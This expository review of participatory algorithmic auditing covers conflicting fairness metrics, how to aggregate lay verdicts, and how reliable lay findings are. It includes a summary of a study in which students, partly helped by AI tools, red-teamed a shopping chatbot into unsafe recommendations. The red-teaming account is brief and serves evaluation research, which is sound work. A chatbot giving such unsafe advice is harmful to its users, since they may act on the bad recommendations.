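The lender could meet both demographic parity and equal opportunity only by approving 15 more under-25s, none of them creditworthy. This would bring approvals in that group to 60 and keep the approval rate among its creditworthy members at 80%. The lender would then approve 40% of the young applicants who would default, compared with 13% of the older ones. Some of the young people it was trying to help would end up with debts they could not pay.

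Conflicts between group and individual metrics are less strict but can still matter. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the way to equalise rates between groups with the least loss in overall performance is generally to use a different cut-off for each group. A lender that did this would sometimes change its decision if an applicant's recorded age changed, so it would do worse on counterfactual fairness. In the study of self-written criteria, participants combined demographic parity and counterfactual fairness more often than any other pair. They may not have realised that a lender might struggle to meet both.

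In the dispute over COMPAS, a system American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend, each side judged the system by a different metric. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups (Matsui Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), that when two groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect predictor can meet the developer's standard and also give the same average score to reoffenders in both groups, and likewise to non-reoffenders. The developer could therefore defend COMPAS with a true finding that did not address ProPublica's.

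Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. If two groups' data differ at all, the model may satisfy every criterion on the list and still violate another. This result depends partly on their broad definition of a criterion, which covers almost any statistical comparison between groups, including ones nobody would object to. Auditors still have good reason to write "passes these four criteria" instead of "is fair".

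These proofs are about exact equality, but participants mostly tolerated small gaps. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying metrics that conflict in theory, once the researchers relaxed the requirement slightly. How much relaxing it helps depends on the base rates. If the base rates of the lender's groups differed by 5 points, equal error rates would leave an approval gap of 3.5 points, which is within the limits of 15 of the 18 EARN participants. With the actual difference of 20 points, the gap would be 14 points, which is within the limits of only four.

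Bargh and colleagues recommend examining base rates before relying on demographic parity. In a participatory audit, organisers could do this before participants choose their metrics, and show them which combinations cannot be satisfied together. They should also explain that social conditions can shape base rates. For instance, young applicants may repay less often because earlier lenders charged them more, and a participant might reasonably want the lender to bear some of the resulting cost.

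### Voting or reporting separate verdicts

Voting is quicker than negotiation and produces an answer unless there is a tie. Luo and colleagues tried a points system on the individual rankings, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity won with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Only seven of the 18 people ranked the winner first, but 15 had it in their top three, so it was a reasonable choice for the group.

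It is less clear which metric came second. Consistency scored more points than counterfactual fairness, but all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness and only one adopted consistency. A member of Team 1 pointed out how hard it would be to explain which applicants counted as neighbours. People had assigned their points before hearing this objection, so it could influence only the negotiated result. However, negotiation also gave more influence to whoever talked most.

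The method of counting can also change which option wins. Counterfactual fairness would have come second if only first choices had counted. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) cites Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual preferences can satisfy a small set of reasonable fairness conditions at once. Organisers therefore cannot find a perfect rule, but they can decide which rule to use before they see the rankings.

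A median is a safer way to combine participants' thresholds than a mean. If the participant who set the limit at 30 points had chosen 100 instead, the mean group threshold would have risen from 9.28 to about 13 points, while the median would have stayed at 9. One person with an extreme view or a stake in the result therefore has less influence on the median. But a median of 9 still does not represent the two participants who would accept no gap at all.

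The auditor can instead leave the standards separate and report how many participants a system would satisfy. The table does this with the EARN participants' group thresholds:

| Gap between groups | Participants who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 of 18 |
| 4 points | 15 of 18 |
| 9 points | 9 of 18 |
| 12 points | 4 of 18 |
| 15 points | 3 of 18 |

If participants had set these limits for approval rates, the report on the lender could record that three of them found its 15-point gap acceptable. It could also record that the lender met equal opportunity exactly, and list the metric each participant had asked for. Participants could all keep their own standards, and readers could see whether those who judged that the lender had failed were mostly under 25.

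Separate verdicts take longer to read, and they let a company quote only the most favorable one. The lender could advertise its perfect score for equal opportunity, much as the developer of COMPAS defended its product by citing the metric it passed. The auditor can make selective quotation harder by putting the conflicting findings in the same sentence of the summary.

The lender must also act on the findings, and it can only run one policy at a time. If it has to choose between closing the approval gap and keeping error rates equal, 18 separate verdicts won't settle the choice. A vote or a negotiated compromise could, but participants rarely have the authority to bind other applicants. The auditor should therefore report the separate verdicts and present any vote or agreement as additional advice, with the number of people who dissented.

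## How far lay auditors' findings can be relied on

Reporting each participant's verdict separately doesn't make any of them correct. If three people in a workshop conclude that a lender treats young applicants unfairly, a regulator who did not attend needs a reason to believe them.

### Three tests of a lay finding

A lay finding can serve as audit evidence if it passes three tests:

1. Other people can reproduce it.
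2. It bears on the criterion.
3. It is not an artefact of the session, meaning something that the facilitators' prompts, examples or choice of task produced.

Suppose a participant counts eight Europeans in the top ten results for "famous doctor". Others can repeat the count, which helps them judge the system by a standard about regional balance but not by one about accuracy. The facilitator may have happened to pick an unusually skewed query, so the auditors should try other queries too. Professional testers face the same limit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* explains that a system shown to cope with one kind of change may not cope with another. For example, an image classifier that passes a test with grainy pictures may still fail on pictures taken in fog.

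Prompting distorts participants' ratings more than their counts. Eight of the ten doctors are European whether or not a facilitator tells the group to look at nationality. If the facilitator shows a video about bias and then asks how serious the problem is, the answers may partly reflect the video. Prompting also undermines any claim that participants would have noticed the problem unaided.

Audit findings can be hard to reproduce, whoever makes them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, warns that current algorithm audits in general may be hard to reproduce and may stay valid only briefly. A lay auditor who saves the query, the date and a screenshot has dealt with part of this problem.

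### Noticing harms and judging them

People who favour lay auditing often claim both that lay auditors notice harms experts miss and that their judgements are reliable. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, lay auditors may catch every harm that experts miss but also often report harms where there are none.

Twitter apparently tested its image-cropping tool for gender and racial bias before release and found none, according to Lam, Pan and colleagues in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. In 2020, users found that the tool tended to focus on white faces and on women. The discovery was partly an accident. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), a student was posting images to illustrate a problem with another system when Twitter's previews repeatedly showed only the parts with white faces. The case shows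 that users can catch what a company's own test misses, but not how often they are right, because nobody counted the suspicions about Twitter that turned out to be wrong.

Some audit processes need users only to notice problems. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) describes one in which users report how a model failed, and developers analyse the reports, validate the patterns they see and improve the model. The reports are leads, so a wrong one wastes only some of the developers' time. But the developers decide which leads become findings, and participatory auditing is meant to take that decision away from them. If lay auditors are to make findings themselves, their judgement has to be tested too.

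### "End-User Audits"

In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a way to audit a whole system instead of reporting single mistakes. The system was Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as *The New York Times* use it to flag or reject readers' comments. The researchers chose it because experts had already audited it, according to *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), a news article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

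Nobody can rate thousands of comments in one sitting, so the researchers built a tool called IndieLabel that estimates the ratings a person would give. An audit takes about half an hour:

1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample includes extra comments near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic.
2. IndieLabel predicts how the auditor would rate thousands of other comments. It uses the individual ratings in Perspective API's own training data, much as a film site predicts what someone will like from the tastes of similar viewers.
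3. The auditor picks a topic and sees where Perspective API's scores differ from the predicted ratings.
4. The auditor reads some of these comments, selects examples and writes a report for the developers.

The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, which suggests that they were not just reporting personal irritations. They also raised problems that had received little attention. For example, Perspective API often failed to flag veiled hate, and it wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed.

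IndieLabel makes findings easier to check because a report can cover a pattern across many comments. However, the tool compares Perspective API's output with a prediction of the auditor's opinion, so some apparent disagreements may be prediction errors. An auditor can catch these errors by reading the comments, so a finding is most reliable when it is based on examples the auditor has read.

Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable in their community. Neither side was necessarily mistaken, because they were applying different standards. Disagreement between lay auditors is therefore evidence of unreliability only if they apply the same criterion to the same output.

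Lam and colleagues later released a public version of IndieLabel that sends reports to a database of AI vulnerabilities. *MonitrLLM* (2026) builds on the idea of end-user audits to evaluate language models. It collects people's ordinary conversations with the models and emphasizes what the users wanted and whether they think they got it. Users are the best judges of whether they got what they wanted. A user who reports that a chatbot's answer about chest pain was unhelpful is hard to contradict, but may not know whether the answer was medically safe.

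### Lay ratings of 13 government systems

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested lay judgement more directly. They wrote descriptions of 13 public-sector AI systems, based on real deployments, and recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants watched a three-minute video about AI bias and answered two questions about it. The researchers removed anyone who got either question wrong. The rest studied a worked example in which a fictional social worker audits a hiring system.

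Each participant then judged up to three of the systems. They rated from 1 to 5 how risky a mistake would be, ticked the groups it might harm, and chose which group developers should focus on most.

The paper gives 110 participants in some places and 130 in others, and one analysis includes 107. The published table contains 330 risk ratings, three for each of 110 people, so probably 130 people filled in the first questionnaire and 110 completed the audit. The table covers 12 of the 13 systems, omitting the one that personalises coursework.

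The researchers tested whether participants could tell dangerous systems from harmless ones by comparing their ratings with "expert" severity scores, which the researchers had produced themselves.

| Researchers' severity score | Participants' average risk rating |
|---|---|
| 5 | Immigration fraud detection 4.34, sex differences in opioid side effects 4.00, housing allocation 3.86 |
| 4 | Industrial pollution 3.91, COVID vaccine distribution 3.87, urban air quality 3.61 |
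| 3 | Misinformation detection 3.92, forest fire risk 3.86 |
| 2 | University enrolment forecasts 3.71, student performance 3.22, renewable energy 3.13 |
| 1 | Evaluating teaching materials 4.00 |

Participants' ratings rose by 0.14 points for each extra point of severity. The result is statistically significant, so they were not answering at random. But the effect is small, with a predicted difference of only 0.56 points between the least and most severe systems.

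Participants and researchers disagreed most about the system for teaching materials. The researchers gave it their lowest score and called it "low-risk content tagging", but they also described it as assessing how well teaching materials work across schools and identifying areas for standardisation. A mistake could change what thousands of children learn, so the participants may have seen a risk that the researchers missed. The two groups also answered different questions. Participants rated the risk of a mistake, while the researchers also considered how likely the harm was to fall disproportionately on some people.

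### Consistent people and inconsistent verdicts

About 37% of the variation in risk ratings arose because some people gave higher ratings than others whichever system they were judging. Jackson and colleagues see this as a sign of "principled subjectivity", meaning that people keep to their own values while adapting to each case.

This consistency is only partly useful for an audit, because the verdict depends on who gives it. The variance between individuals was 0.32, a standard deviation of about 0.57 points ($\sqrt{0.32}$). That is as large as the gap between the least and most severe systems. A single person's rating therefore depends about as much on the person as on the system.

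Averaging ratings from more people reduces the effect of individual outlook. With 30 people, the standard deviation due to outlook falls from 0.57 to about 0.1 points ($0.57/\sqrt{30}$). But averaging doesn't remove an influence that everyone shares, such as the video or Eric's example.

The wording of questions can have a large effect too. In the same study, 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but almost half (49.5%) also agreed that algorithms should pursue only their main goals, without considering those needs. At least 39% must have agreed with both. The researchers suggest that people were unsure what "main goals" meant. If an audit had asked only one of these questions, the public standard it reported would have depended on which one it asked.

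### Who might be harmed, and who comes first

Participants seemed good at identifying vulnerable groups. In 81.5% of responses, they named at least one group that the researchers expected the system to affect. On average, they named 51.6% of the expected groups. They were best at spotting effects related to race and national origin, and often missed effects related to being a parent (29% identified), age (43%) and gender (50%).

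These scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers expected effects on poorer people in 10 of the 11 systems for which they listed any groups. Someone who ticked "socioeconomic status" every time, without reading the descriptions, would have named an expected group about 91% of the time. Someone who always ticked both socioeconomic status and race would have matched about 47% of the expected groups, close to the participants' average. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether participants thought carefully about each system.

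Jackson and colleagues also report a gap between recognising a bias and giving it priority. Participants mentioned veterans and parents more often as people at risk than as the group developers should focus on. The reverse was true for socioeconomic status. The researchers conclude that people may struggle to turn awareness of bias into design choices.

The evidence for this gap is weak. The differences were small enough to arise by chance. The standardised residuals were no larger than 1.52, and statisticians usually look for about 2. The questions also made a gap likely, since participants could tick many groups as at risk but had to say which was *most* important. Someone who notices that a housing system may harm veterans and poor families, and puts poor families first, is still acting on what they noticed. Organisers should still record the two answers separately, because a list of priorities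 alone would leave out harms that participants noticed.

Age, gender, income and minority status had no clear effect on the risk ratings. Jackson and colleagues infer that organisers should concentrate on helping people deliberate rather than on recruiting a demographic cross-section. A sample of about 110, with only two non-binary people and five immigrants or refugees, is too small to support that. The researchers also acknowledge that the participants were standing in for the people such systems affect. A refugee whose application the fraud detector has flagged might notice things that a Prolific worker reading a paragraph about it would miss.

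### Experts disagree as well

Jackson and colleagues' benchmark would be more convincing if outside experts had set it, but experts' ratings of harm are not very reliable either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) compares experts who rated the safety of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. The most lenient expert's ratings averaged 4.19 and the strictest's 3.64, a gap about as large as the standard deviation between lay raters in Jackson and colleagues' study. The gap was also systematic, with the lenient expert giving the higher score in 52% of comparisons and the lower one in only 15%, apparently because the two had different standards for an adequate response.

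*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of medical AI decisions, reports that clinicians agreed less about potential harm than about anything else they judged. An AI judge could not replace them, since it rated 50% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings.

Lay auditors who disagree with one expert about harm are not necessarily wrong. A fair test would need several experts and a measure of how far they agree. If two experts' ratings differ by half a point, it is unreasonable to expect lay auditors' ratings to come closer than that to either expert's.

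Auditors can also require a minimum level of agreement among lay people. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating the harms of AI, generally keeps a harm if at least half of the annotators choose it. This filters out careless answers, but it can also discard the answer of the one person who knows that a community has reclaimed a slur. Annotators may choose at most two harms per scenario, so the method would also miss a harm that everyone recognised but ranked third. Agreement is therefore a poor test of whether a harm is real, though it is a reasonable test of how widely people share a concern.

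### What AI assistance changed

AI tools can now do part of a lay auditor's work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students at an American university to make a shopping chatbot fail, for instance by getting it to recommend a supplement instead of medication. Most had no experience of this kind of testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI tools, and about half used the tools first. One tool suggested messages to send, another, called the Detector, flagged possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted the report.

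| | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that succeeded, in the students' judgement | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Average number of attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The students judged whether their own attacks had succeeded, so the higher success rate may mean that they attacked better, or that they became more willing to call an attack successful once the Detector had flagged a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking experts to judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

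A discrepancy in the records makes such a check more important. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 messages, and the students entered the same type of failure in 264 of those cases, but they counted only 51 messages as successful attacks. At least 82 messages must have been rated high or critical in severity without being counted as successes. The students may have counted only the failures they were aiming for, or they may have left the Detector's labels in place without much thought. The severity ratings alone make the chatbot look much more dangerous than the successes alone do.

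The students also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One said that when using AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". If 50 students all accept the Detector's verdict, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the verdict itself. The Detector and the chatbot also both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they could share blind spots.

The suggested messages helped students who were short of ideas, but six said they were drawn into copying the AI's style. As a group, the students had already tried every type of attack without help, so the tools spread existing strategies to more people instead of adding new ones. If attacks become more alike, an audit could lose some of the variety that is a main reason for inviting lay people.

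### What practitioners needed before acting

Park and colleagues then showed the students' records to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online commerce. Besides a list of failures, they wanted to know what the students had tested and how often, including unsuccessful attacks, because five failures in six attempts mean something different from five in 500. One asked whether the team could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. The practitioners also wanted evidence about the auditing tools, such as when the attack strategies were last updated.

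Park and colleagues recommend recording the full sequence of messages, the reason for the verdict, which parts an AI tool wrote, and which versions of the tools and the chatbot were used. Without the versions, fewer failures could mean that the chatbot had improved or only that the Detector had become more lenient.

Even with good records, the practitioners disagreed about which failures to address first. One started with the most severe, another started with the most common, and a third would escalate problems of privacy, fairness or policy however rare they were. The sample is tiny, and three of the researchers work at eBay, so a regulator or consumer group might need different things from a record.

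### Why a clean result is weaker than a reported failure

Lay auditors are more convincing when they find a problem than when they find none. In the search workshop, participants accepted a planted result until facilitators had prompted them several times. Without those prompts, they would have approved a ranking that someone had tampered with.

A small group of auditors can show that a fault exists, but their failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none. One person is enough to show that a reporting button does not work, and a second person can confirm it. But if each auditor has a 10% chance of noticing a fault, 17 auditors working independently will all miss it about one time in six ($0.9^{17} \approx 0.17$). People in a workshop see the same examples and hear one another's opinions, so they are not independent and the real risk is probably higher.

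A report should therefore record a pass only if the auditors ran a defined test, such as checking 500 results for publishers' names, and the system met the threshold. If they only explored the system and noticed no problems, the verdict should be "not determined".

### The missing comparison

Few studies have compared lay auditors with experts, and none of these had both audit the same system under the same conditions:

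| Study | What lay people examined | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | A toxicity detector | Earlier expert audits of the same software |
| Jackson and colleagues | Descriptions of government systems | The researchers' own ratings |
| Park and colleagues | A shopping chatbot | The same people's work without AI tools |
| Rezk and colleagues | A search engine | Relevance scores based on one researcher's judgements |
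| Pranav and colleagues | Descriptions of four kinds of system | No other audit |

Lam and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct comparison of lay auditors and experts on a single system. But the experts worked earlier and without IndieLabel, and they might also have found the problem with reclaimed slurs if they had used it. Twitter's cropping tool allows another such comparison, between the company's test and what its users discovered, but this comparison was unplanned and involved a few testers and a very large number of users.

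A better comparison would start with one working system, such as a search engine, in which an outsider has planted ten faults. The researchers would randomly assign the audit to teams of lay people, teams of experts, and teams of experts who had first interviewed users. The third group is included because experts who listen to users might notice the same harms as lay auditors. Every team would get the same criteria, access and budget. Equal budgets would be fairer than equal numbers because twenty volunteers might cost as much as two consultants. A facilitator would prompt half of the teams of each kind, to show how much the prompts contribute to what teams find.

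The researchers would then remove the auditors' names from the reports and give them to people who had not taken part. Technical staff would try to reproduce each problem. People affected by the system would decide whether the reproducible ones breached the criteria, since experts might dismiss harms they had not thought of. The study could then report four numbers for each kind of team:

- how many planted faults it found
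- how many of its reported problems nobody could reproduce
- how many reproducible problems did not breach a criterion
- how many genuine problems it found that no other kind of team did

Real problems that only lay teams found would support the claim that they notice what experts miss. Counting their false alarms and missed faults would test whether their judgements are reliable. Lay teams might find problems that experts miss and still judge unreliably, in which case organisers could use them to find problems and have someone else confirm each one.

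Researchers could plant only the faults they could imagine, while the main argument for lay auditors is that they notice what nobody imagined. Any faults the auditors found that had not been planted would therefore matter most, even though researchers would have no list of correct answers to check them against. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison between lay auditors and experts on different systems, because people who know how a slur is used may outperform experts on a toxicity detector and still miss a tampered search result.
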